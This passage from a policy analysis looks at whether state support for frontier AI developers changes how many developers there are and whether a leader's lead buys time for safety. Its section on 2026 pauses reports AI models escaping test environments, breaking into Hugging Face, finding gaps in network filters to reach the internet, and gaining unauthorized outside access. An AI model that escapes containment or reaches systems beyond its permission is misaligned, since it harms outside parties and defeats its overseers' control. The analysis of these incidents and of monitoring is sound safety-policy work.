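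The estimate also has to include the effect on rivals. Suppose support raises a champion's chance of being at the frontier in two years from 10 to 30 percent, but lowers the chances of two rivals from 50 to 45 percent each. The expected number of frontier developers rises by only 0.1, because the champion adds 0.2 and the two rivals together subtract 0.1. Counting only the champion would overstate the gain by a factor of two.

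Comparing supported companies with unsupported ones can be misleading, because governments tend to choose companies that are already doing well. Suppose four of ten developers would survive with or without support, and the government supports three of those four. All the supported companies survive, compared with one in seven of the others, even though the support changed nothing. Rescues have the opposite effect on the comparison, making support look harmful. Britain helped ICL because it was failing, so ICL's later troubles don't show that the help did harm.

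### Eight developers

The next table applies the four questions to eight developers. Confidence is high when the answer would be the same even if the state's share were several times larger than it appears. It is medium when one important amount is secret or the comparison is imperfect, and low when both are true or there is no comparison.

| Developer | Started | Main state support | State's share of resources | Comparison | Effect on its place in the count | Confidence |
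|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, United States | 2015 | Pentagon award in 2025, help for the Ohio campus in 2026 | Award worth under 1 percent of 2025 revenue | Meta competes without such an award | None so far | High |
| Anthropic, United States | 2021 | Pentagon award in 2025, restrictions in 2026 | Award worth at most 0.25 percent of current computing costs | Meta | None | High |
| SpaceXAI, United States | 2023 | Pentagon award in 2025, NASA's earlier support for SpaceX | Up to a fifth of expected 2025 revenue | Meta | Little | Medium |
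| DeepSeek, China | 2023 | Reported talks with the national AI fund in 2026 | Apparently small before 2026 | Moonshot, with mostly private investors | Little so far | Medium |
| Zhipu, China | 2019 | About $250 million from local governments' investors in 2025 | Undisclosed | Moonshot scores higher | Unclear | Low |
| Mistral, France | 2023 | Public investment and loans since 2023 | Undisclosed, probably a minority | Aleph Alpha gave up large general models | None at the frontier, some on its size | Medium |
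| LG AI Research, South Korea | 2020 | Borrowed chips since 2025 | Undisclosed, but its parent is rich | Naver kept investing after elimination | None at the frontier | Medium |
| Motif, South Korea | 2025 | Borrowed chips in 2026 | About half to two-thirds | No similar startup | Possibly decisive with a looser cutoff | Low |

The American entries are the most certain because the federal awards are so small relative to the developers' spending. Anthropic's award could bring in about $100 million a year, while its spending on computing had reached almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, by You's estimate. Even if other federal work were worth ten times as much as the award, it would cover only 2.5 percent of that spending. OpenAI and Anthropic also had leading models before they received the awards.

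SpaceXAI is harder to judge. The Pentagon award came too late to have created it, but its parent, SpaceX, might not have survived without NASA's contracts in the 2000s. The link between those contracts and SpaceXAI is weak, because Elon Musk could have funded an AI developer from his other companies. Still, whether a developer owes its existence to state support can depend on how far back one looks.

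DeepSeek was funded by High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, so direct state support probably doesn't explain its rise. It may still have benefited from public universities and cheap electricity, as its Chinese competitors did. Comparing it with competitors such as Moonshot can't show the effect of help that both received.

Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University, which is public, so the state contributed to its start even though no ministry set out to create a champion. Epoch AI estimates that training GLM-4, which Zhipu released in January 2024, took more than 10²⁵ operations. The local governments' $250 million arrived more than a year later. It may have helped Zhipu keep up, but it can't explain how the company first became a serious developer.

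Motif is the developer most likely to have entered the count because of state support. It had raised $17 million from investors, and the government lent it chips for six months, a loan worth about $30 million. The loan made up 64 percent of the combined total, or 47 percent if it is counted only as the $15 million that computing for Motif's latest model reportedly cost. Motif's score in August was 75 percent of the leader's. South Korea may therefore have added a frontier developer and then dropped it from the contest if the cutoff is 70 percent of the leader's score, but it never had one if the cutoff is 90 percent.

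State support therefore does not explain why any of the three developers at the top of the index are there. It has larger effects among the 47 organizations in the OECD's loosest count, where a few tens of millions of dollars can determine whether a company trains its own model.

### Exits that the count misses

Dates of entry and exit can be hard to pin down. Aleph Alpha gave up large general models in 2024, two years before it agreed to merge with Cohere, so the merger did not reduce the number of competitors. Treating the merger as the exit could lead someone to blame it on events in 2025, after the company had already stopped competing.

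In 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection, an American developer with two models on Epoch AI's list. What remained of the company stayed open and turned to selling AI to businesses, so a company register would show no exit. When SpaceX acquired xAI, a company disappeared, but its models and data centers continued under a new owner.

New York's law may make some of these changes easier to follow. Large developers must file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years and whenever ownership of the model changes, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). If the state publishes enough of these statements, researchers could follow a model from one owner to the next, but they would still miss a team that leaves for another employer without the model.

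Developers can also improve and still drop out of the count if the top score rises faster. Mistral's newest model scores about five times as high as its predecessor, but a developer with 50 percent of the top score in October needed a score about 12 percent higher by late November to stay at 50 percent. A company with state support could get better every year and still fall below the cutoff. The support may have slowed its decline relative to the top score, but it would look like a failure in a simple before-and-after comparison.

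A company that leaves a government program may still develop models, as none of the companies dropped from South Korea's contest had to stop training them. LG AI Research stayed in the contest with about half the leading model's score, so membership is a poor guide to which companies are competitive.

These eliminations may eventually provide better evidence than the table. The ministry removed Naver because of a late independence rule, not because of Naver's scores. If Naver falls behind SK Telecom, a company of broadly similar means that kept its place, the loss of support would be a plausible cause. One pair of companies can't prove this, especially as Naver may apply for the larger frontier project, but comparing them is fairer than comparing winners with teams that officials judged to be worse.

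The developers that never started are the hardest to count. Researchers who studied China's shipyards could estimate how many would have opened without subsidies because they had data on well over a hundred openings. Frontier AI has had perhaps a dozen new developers. If investors turned down a new team in 2025 because they expected governments to favor OpenAI or Mistral, no list of models would include that team. American limits on chip sales may also have kept some Chinese teams from starting, so a table of state support shows only part of states' effect on the number of developers.

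## Whether a state-backed leader gains time for safety

Some people would accept fewer frontier developers if the strongest one used its lead to be careful. A company can spend three extra months testing a model if its nearest rival is a year behind, but it may lose customers by doing so if rivals are only a few weeks behind. On this view, a government that strengthens the leader also gives it more time for safety work.

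The argument depends on five claims:

1. State support increases the leader's lead.
2. The leader can then slow down without a rival overtaking it.
3. It chooses to slow down instead of pulling further ahead.
4. The government lets it slow down.
5. The extra time makes its AI safer.

If each of the five claims had a 70 percent chance of being true given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true would be about 17 percent.

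So far, state support has added little to anyone's lead. Federal awards are tiny compared with what the leading American companies spend, and most other governments back developers that are far behind. If one of those developers caught up, the lead would shrink. Restrictions on chip sales to China probably add more to the American lead than any grant, because they slow the developers trying to catch up.

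### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race to develop the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

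A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone else's capability, and the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of almost s − Δ. If it stays behind, it expects s(1 − e). Overtaking is not worthwhile if s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader gains nothing by being less safe than it has to be, so it chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is 1 or more.

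With a lead of 0.2 and hostility of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.4 without giving the second team a reason to overtake it, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.6, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.4, and would prefer that to the expected payoff of 0.3 from staying behind.

If state support doubles the lead to 0.4, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20 percent. But the support may also convince the rival that a hostile government will control the winning AI. If e rises to 1 as a result, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.4, the same as before the support.

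In the model, the risk also depends on the number of teams and what they know about one another. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2 and hostility is 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
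| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams makes close races more likely. The average gap between the best two of n teams is µ/(n + 1), which for µ = 2 is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. Information also increases the danger, because a team has more reason to take risks if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is just behind.

More teams can also lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, with µ at 6 and hostility at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2.1 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

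These results assume that the race ends when one company wins and that only the winner can cause a disaster. In practice, the lead changes hands repeatedly, and a company in second place can have a serious accident. The model also assumes that every precaution slows development, and it ignores that some customers will pay more for a safer product. The most important assumption for the case for champions is that the leader always wants to use its lead for safety because it earns nothing extra by finishing early, whereas a real company can earn more by releasing sooner.

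Every team in the model is also equally likely to be the best, but a developer like Mistral, with less than half the top score, does not reduce the leader's margin. Backing second-tier developers therefore intensifies the race much less than the table suggests, unless those developers get close to the leader.

### How far ahead the leaders are

By late November 2026, OpenAI and Google had both passed the score Anthropic's best model had on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index a month earlier. Anthropic had also improved by then, but its lead was probably a matter of weeks. These scores cover only released models, so a company may be further ahead or behind with models it is still testing.

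The lead over China is longer. Moonshot's best model was 19 points below Anthropic's. Anthropic gained 7 points in the month before, and at that pace 19 points would take less than three months. But progress that month was probably unusually fast, and at a third of that pace 19 points would take about eight months. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of about seven months since 2023.

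A national lead of this kind gives a single American company little time to slow down. If Anthropic paused development for seven months, OpenAI and Google would overtake it long before a Chinese developer did. American companies can use the national lead to gain time for safety only if they all slow down together.

Even then, the lead limits how much time they can gain. Suppose American developers work at half speed while Chinese developers keep their usual pace. A seven-month lead lasts 14 months, during which the Americans make progress that would normally take seven months, so they gain seven months. If they slow down more, they use up the lead sooner but still gain only seven months.

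Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He also expects a coordinated slowdown to preserve the American lead. A slowdown can gain that time and preserve the lead only if Chinese developers slow down too, whether by agreement, for lack of chips or because they have fewer new American models to learn from.

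### One national project instead of several companies

Merging the American developers would remove the domestic rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early case for a government-led project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the US government to become closely involved in the most advanced AI work by 2027 or 2028. He thought a lead of one or two years, instead of one or two months, would leave time to deal with safety problems. A rival that stole the best model would eliminate that lead immediately, and he argued that companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies without the government's help.

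In the race model, a merger is attractive because it lets the leader maintain a higher safety level. Suppose the leader is 0.05 ahead of a domestic rival and 0.4 ahead of a foreign one, with hostility of 0.5 among all three. On its own, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.1. If it merges with the domestic rival, it can maintain 0.8. Even if the merger raises foreign hostility to 1, it can still maintain 0.4, four times its level without the merger.

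Hadshar and Davidson (2024), in *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, an analysis for the research group Forethought, agree that a single project might reduce racing among Western developers. They are less sure about the race with China. A faster American project might get so far ahead that it could relax, or it might prompt China to speed up. Government bureaucracy could also slow the project down. They find it very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad overall, but tentatively guess that it would be bad because it would concentrate power.

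In the race model, a successful AI counts as a good result for the winner however the winner uses it, and there is no separate payoff for the public. A project could therefore be very safe in the model's sense and still give a few officials control that nobody could take back.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang raise another objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). A state that fears a rival's dominance can sabotage the leader instead of trying to outpace it. It might hack the leader's training runs or, in the extreme case, attack its data centers. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They argue that an openly national project would look like a bid for dominance and invite sabotage, so a longer lead could make the leader less secure.

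Sabotage is a less reliable deterrent than nuclear retaliation. A government may not know how close its rival is to a breakthrough, the rival can move its work to other sites, and an attack on a data center could start a war. The threat may still undo the benefit of a long lead, because a developer that expects an attack has a reason to finish quickly, before its rivals act.

### The pauses and proposals of 2026

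In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a closed testing environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. The company used the time to strengthen its testing environments and monitor more of its models' activity.

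Four days before that announcement, Anthropic published a 186-page report concluding that the company did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests, after a mistake gave them an internet connection.

OpenAI's second pause followed an incident on September 20. An agent that was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped the agent's training run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause ended on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

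Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Amodei called for a general slowdown in September. As a first step, he committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. The next step would require companies in democratic countries to cooperate on shared safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. The last step would be an attempt at global coordination. Anthropic was arguably the leader at the time, but it did not promise to slow down if its rivals refused.

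北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams and paused nonessential training. No other account of these measures has appeared, so it is hard to know how much they slowed development of Anthropic's next model.

*Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026) reports that Mistral rejected the call and accused some leading companies of using the moment "to consolidate their market position". Ben Brooks of the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs objected to arbitrary thresholds that would separate large laboratories from newcomers. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, wanted the industry to accelerate even though his company had been the victim in July, but he supported Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside AI companies.

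Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing it down. A slowdown that froze the companies' positions would benefit the leader. However, Anthropic would lose its lead if it slowed down alone, so a company with sincere concerns would also ask its rivals to join. The proposal alone doesn't show which motive mattered more.

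Coordination also carries a legal risk. Amodei asked for an antitrust exemption so that the leading developers could work on safety together. On September 18 a lawsuit in California accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of unlawfully agreeing to slow down, according to 金融界's *欧洲三家AI企业拒绝放缓开发，批美四巨头借安全担忧谋私利* (2026). The plaintiffs argued that customers would benefit less from competition between AI products. American law may therefore discourage the joint slowdown that would let companies use the national lead for safety work.

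On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also says that competition drives progress and prevents a concentration of power, so the company was not asking for a single leader.

OpenAI suggested measuring capability by how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers toward more reinforcement learning. An agreement needs a measure that companies can't appear to satisfy while their models keep improving.

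Sharing such measurements would also tell rivals more about one another's capabilities, which usually raises the risk in the race model. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. Publishing capabilities is therefore most useful after companies have agreed to slow down, and may do harm if they are still racing.

### Did a lead make the pauses possible?

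The pauses do not fit the theory that a secure leader will slow down. OpenAI paused when it was not clearly ahead, while Anthropic, which was arguably ahead, had just said a pause was unnecessary.

| Decision | Clear lead? | Incident or finding | Rule | Pressure on reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | No | Hugging Face breach and Astra's cyber abilities | OpenAI's own safety framework | Departing researchers, critical lawmakers and a planned stock listing |
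| OpenAI's September pause | No | Agent reached the internet | OpenAI's own safety argument for the training run | Second pause in three months |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | No | Poor alignment results | OpenAI's release standards | Recent incidents |
| Anthropic's reported training cuts | At most a few weeks | Unauthorized access during tests | No known requirement | Its public call for a slowdown |

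Incidents best explain the timing. OpenAI stopped some work immediately after the Hugging Face breach, and it stopped the September run because of a specific failure. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a source who traced a broader change in the laboratories' thinking to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI told reporters in August that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that breach, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), but OpenAI's announcement listed the breach among the reasons.

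Company policy also mattered. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, not just before release, if a model reaches "Critical" capability. OpenAI had determined only that Astra might have reached that level. A company with a weaker policy, or one that interpreted the same evidence less cautiously, could have continued.

No known law required any of these pauses, and the federal review of new models was voluntary. American lawmakers were preparing an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), and the threat of legislation may have encouraged OpenAI to act first.

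Reputation probably affected how openly OpenAI paused training. The company announced the September pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it had not paused. Investors considering a stock listing would also want to know that the company could control its models.

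Stopping did little visible harm to OpenAI's competitive position. In late October its best model was one point behind Anthropic's on the Intelligence Index, and in late November it was three points behind but still ahead of Google's. This suggests that a company doesn't need a long lead to pause for a few weeks. It does not show that a company could pause for six months, and some of the harm may appear only in later models, since OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research".

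The extra time produced mixed results. OpenAI's safeguards failed to contain the agent in September, about a month after it announced that it had strengthened them. But its monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报. OpenAI has since removed live internet access from frontier training. This suggests that a few weeks can improve security and monitoring, but training a model to follow the rules reliably may take much longer.

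Amodei thinks extra time for safety work is more useful now than it was in 2023, when some researchers first called for a pause. Models then were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks effectively, so developers had fewer examples of dangerous behavior to study. If he is right, a month's lead helps safety more now than it would have in 2023, but it still helps little if the company uses that month to build a better product.

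### What governments ask for in return

A government that backs a developer usually wants results soon, perhaps because it needs a model for its armed forces or a success to show voters. South Korea's ministry compares its teams about every six months, and none of the three parts of its August score was specifically for safety. A team that spent two of those months on safety tests would have had a third less time to improve its model. If a government owns shares in a developer, those shares also lose value when a delay lowers the company's worth.

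State patrons can press developers for fewer restrictions as well as more speed, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. In Europe, support for domestic AI has made officials suspicious of any slowdown. France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, told Reuters that he could "clearly see their self-interest" in the American proposals. Germany's digital ministry considered it unrealistic to stop AI development, because Europe needs digital sovereignty. Both governments want European developers to catch up, which is difficult if everyone has to slow down.

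Governments sometimes slow a leading company. The June order made Anthropic withdraw its newest models, although the US government owned no shares in the company. But a sudden order gives a developer little chance to plan useful safety work. Conditions written into a grant, a contract or a loan of chips would be more predictable.

One condition of state support could be independent access to the developer. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's November principles for legislation, which include risk assessments, outside audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. A government could require the first three from any developer it supports and give the evaluators the right to report problems directly to the government.

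A government could also release its support in stages. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers be required to document a run's safety before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning. A ministry lending 10,000 chips might lend 2,000 for early experiments and the rest only after independent reviewers accept that documentation. Developers should not lose the remaining chips merely for reporting an incident, or they will have a reason to hide it.

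Safety work needs computing power too. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used to run the monitored models. If 5,000 of the 10,000 chips were running such models, monitoring would need about another 1,000. A government could include these chips in the budget. Otherwise, the developer would have to choose between monitoring and progress. The government could also extend deadlines automatically when a developer stops for safety reasons, so that a two-month pause doesn't cost the company its next payment.

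Governments can impose such conditions most easily when they supply much of a developer's resources. South Korea could set strict terms for its frontier project because the winner will depend on public chips. The US government has less leverage through its AI contracts, since OpenAI or Anthropic could give up $100 million a year without much difficulty. Permits, electricity and export licenses matter more to them. Governments therefore have the most financial leverage over developers that are still far from the most dangerous capabilities.

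Conditions on one company also leave its competitors free to continue. If a champion has to spend three weeks on outside tests before each release and is only three weeks ahead of a domestic rival, the tests use up its lead. A law that applies to every frontier developer avoids this problem and doesn't require a government to choose a champion. It could also exempt smaller developers until their models become dangerous enough, which would answer part of Brooks's objection. But the law wouldn't cover developers in other countries, so the time it could safely provide would depend on the country's lead over them or on an agreement with their governments.
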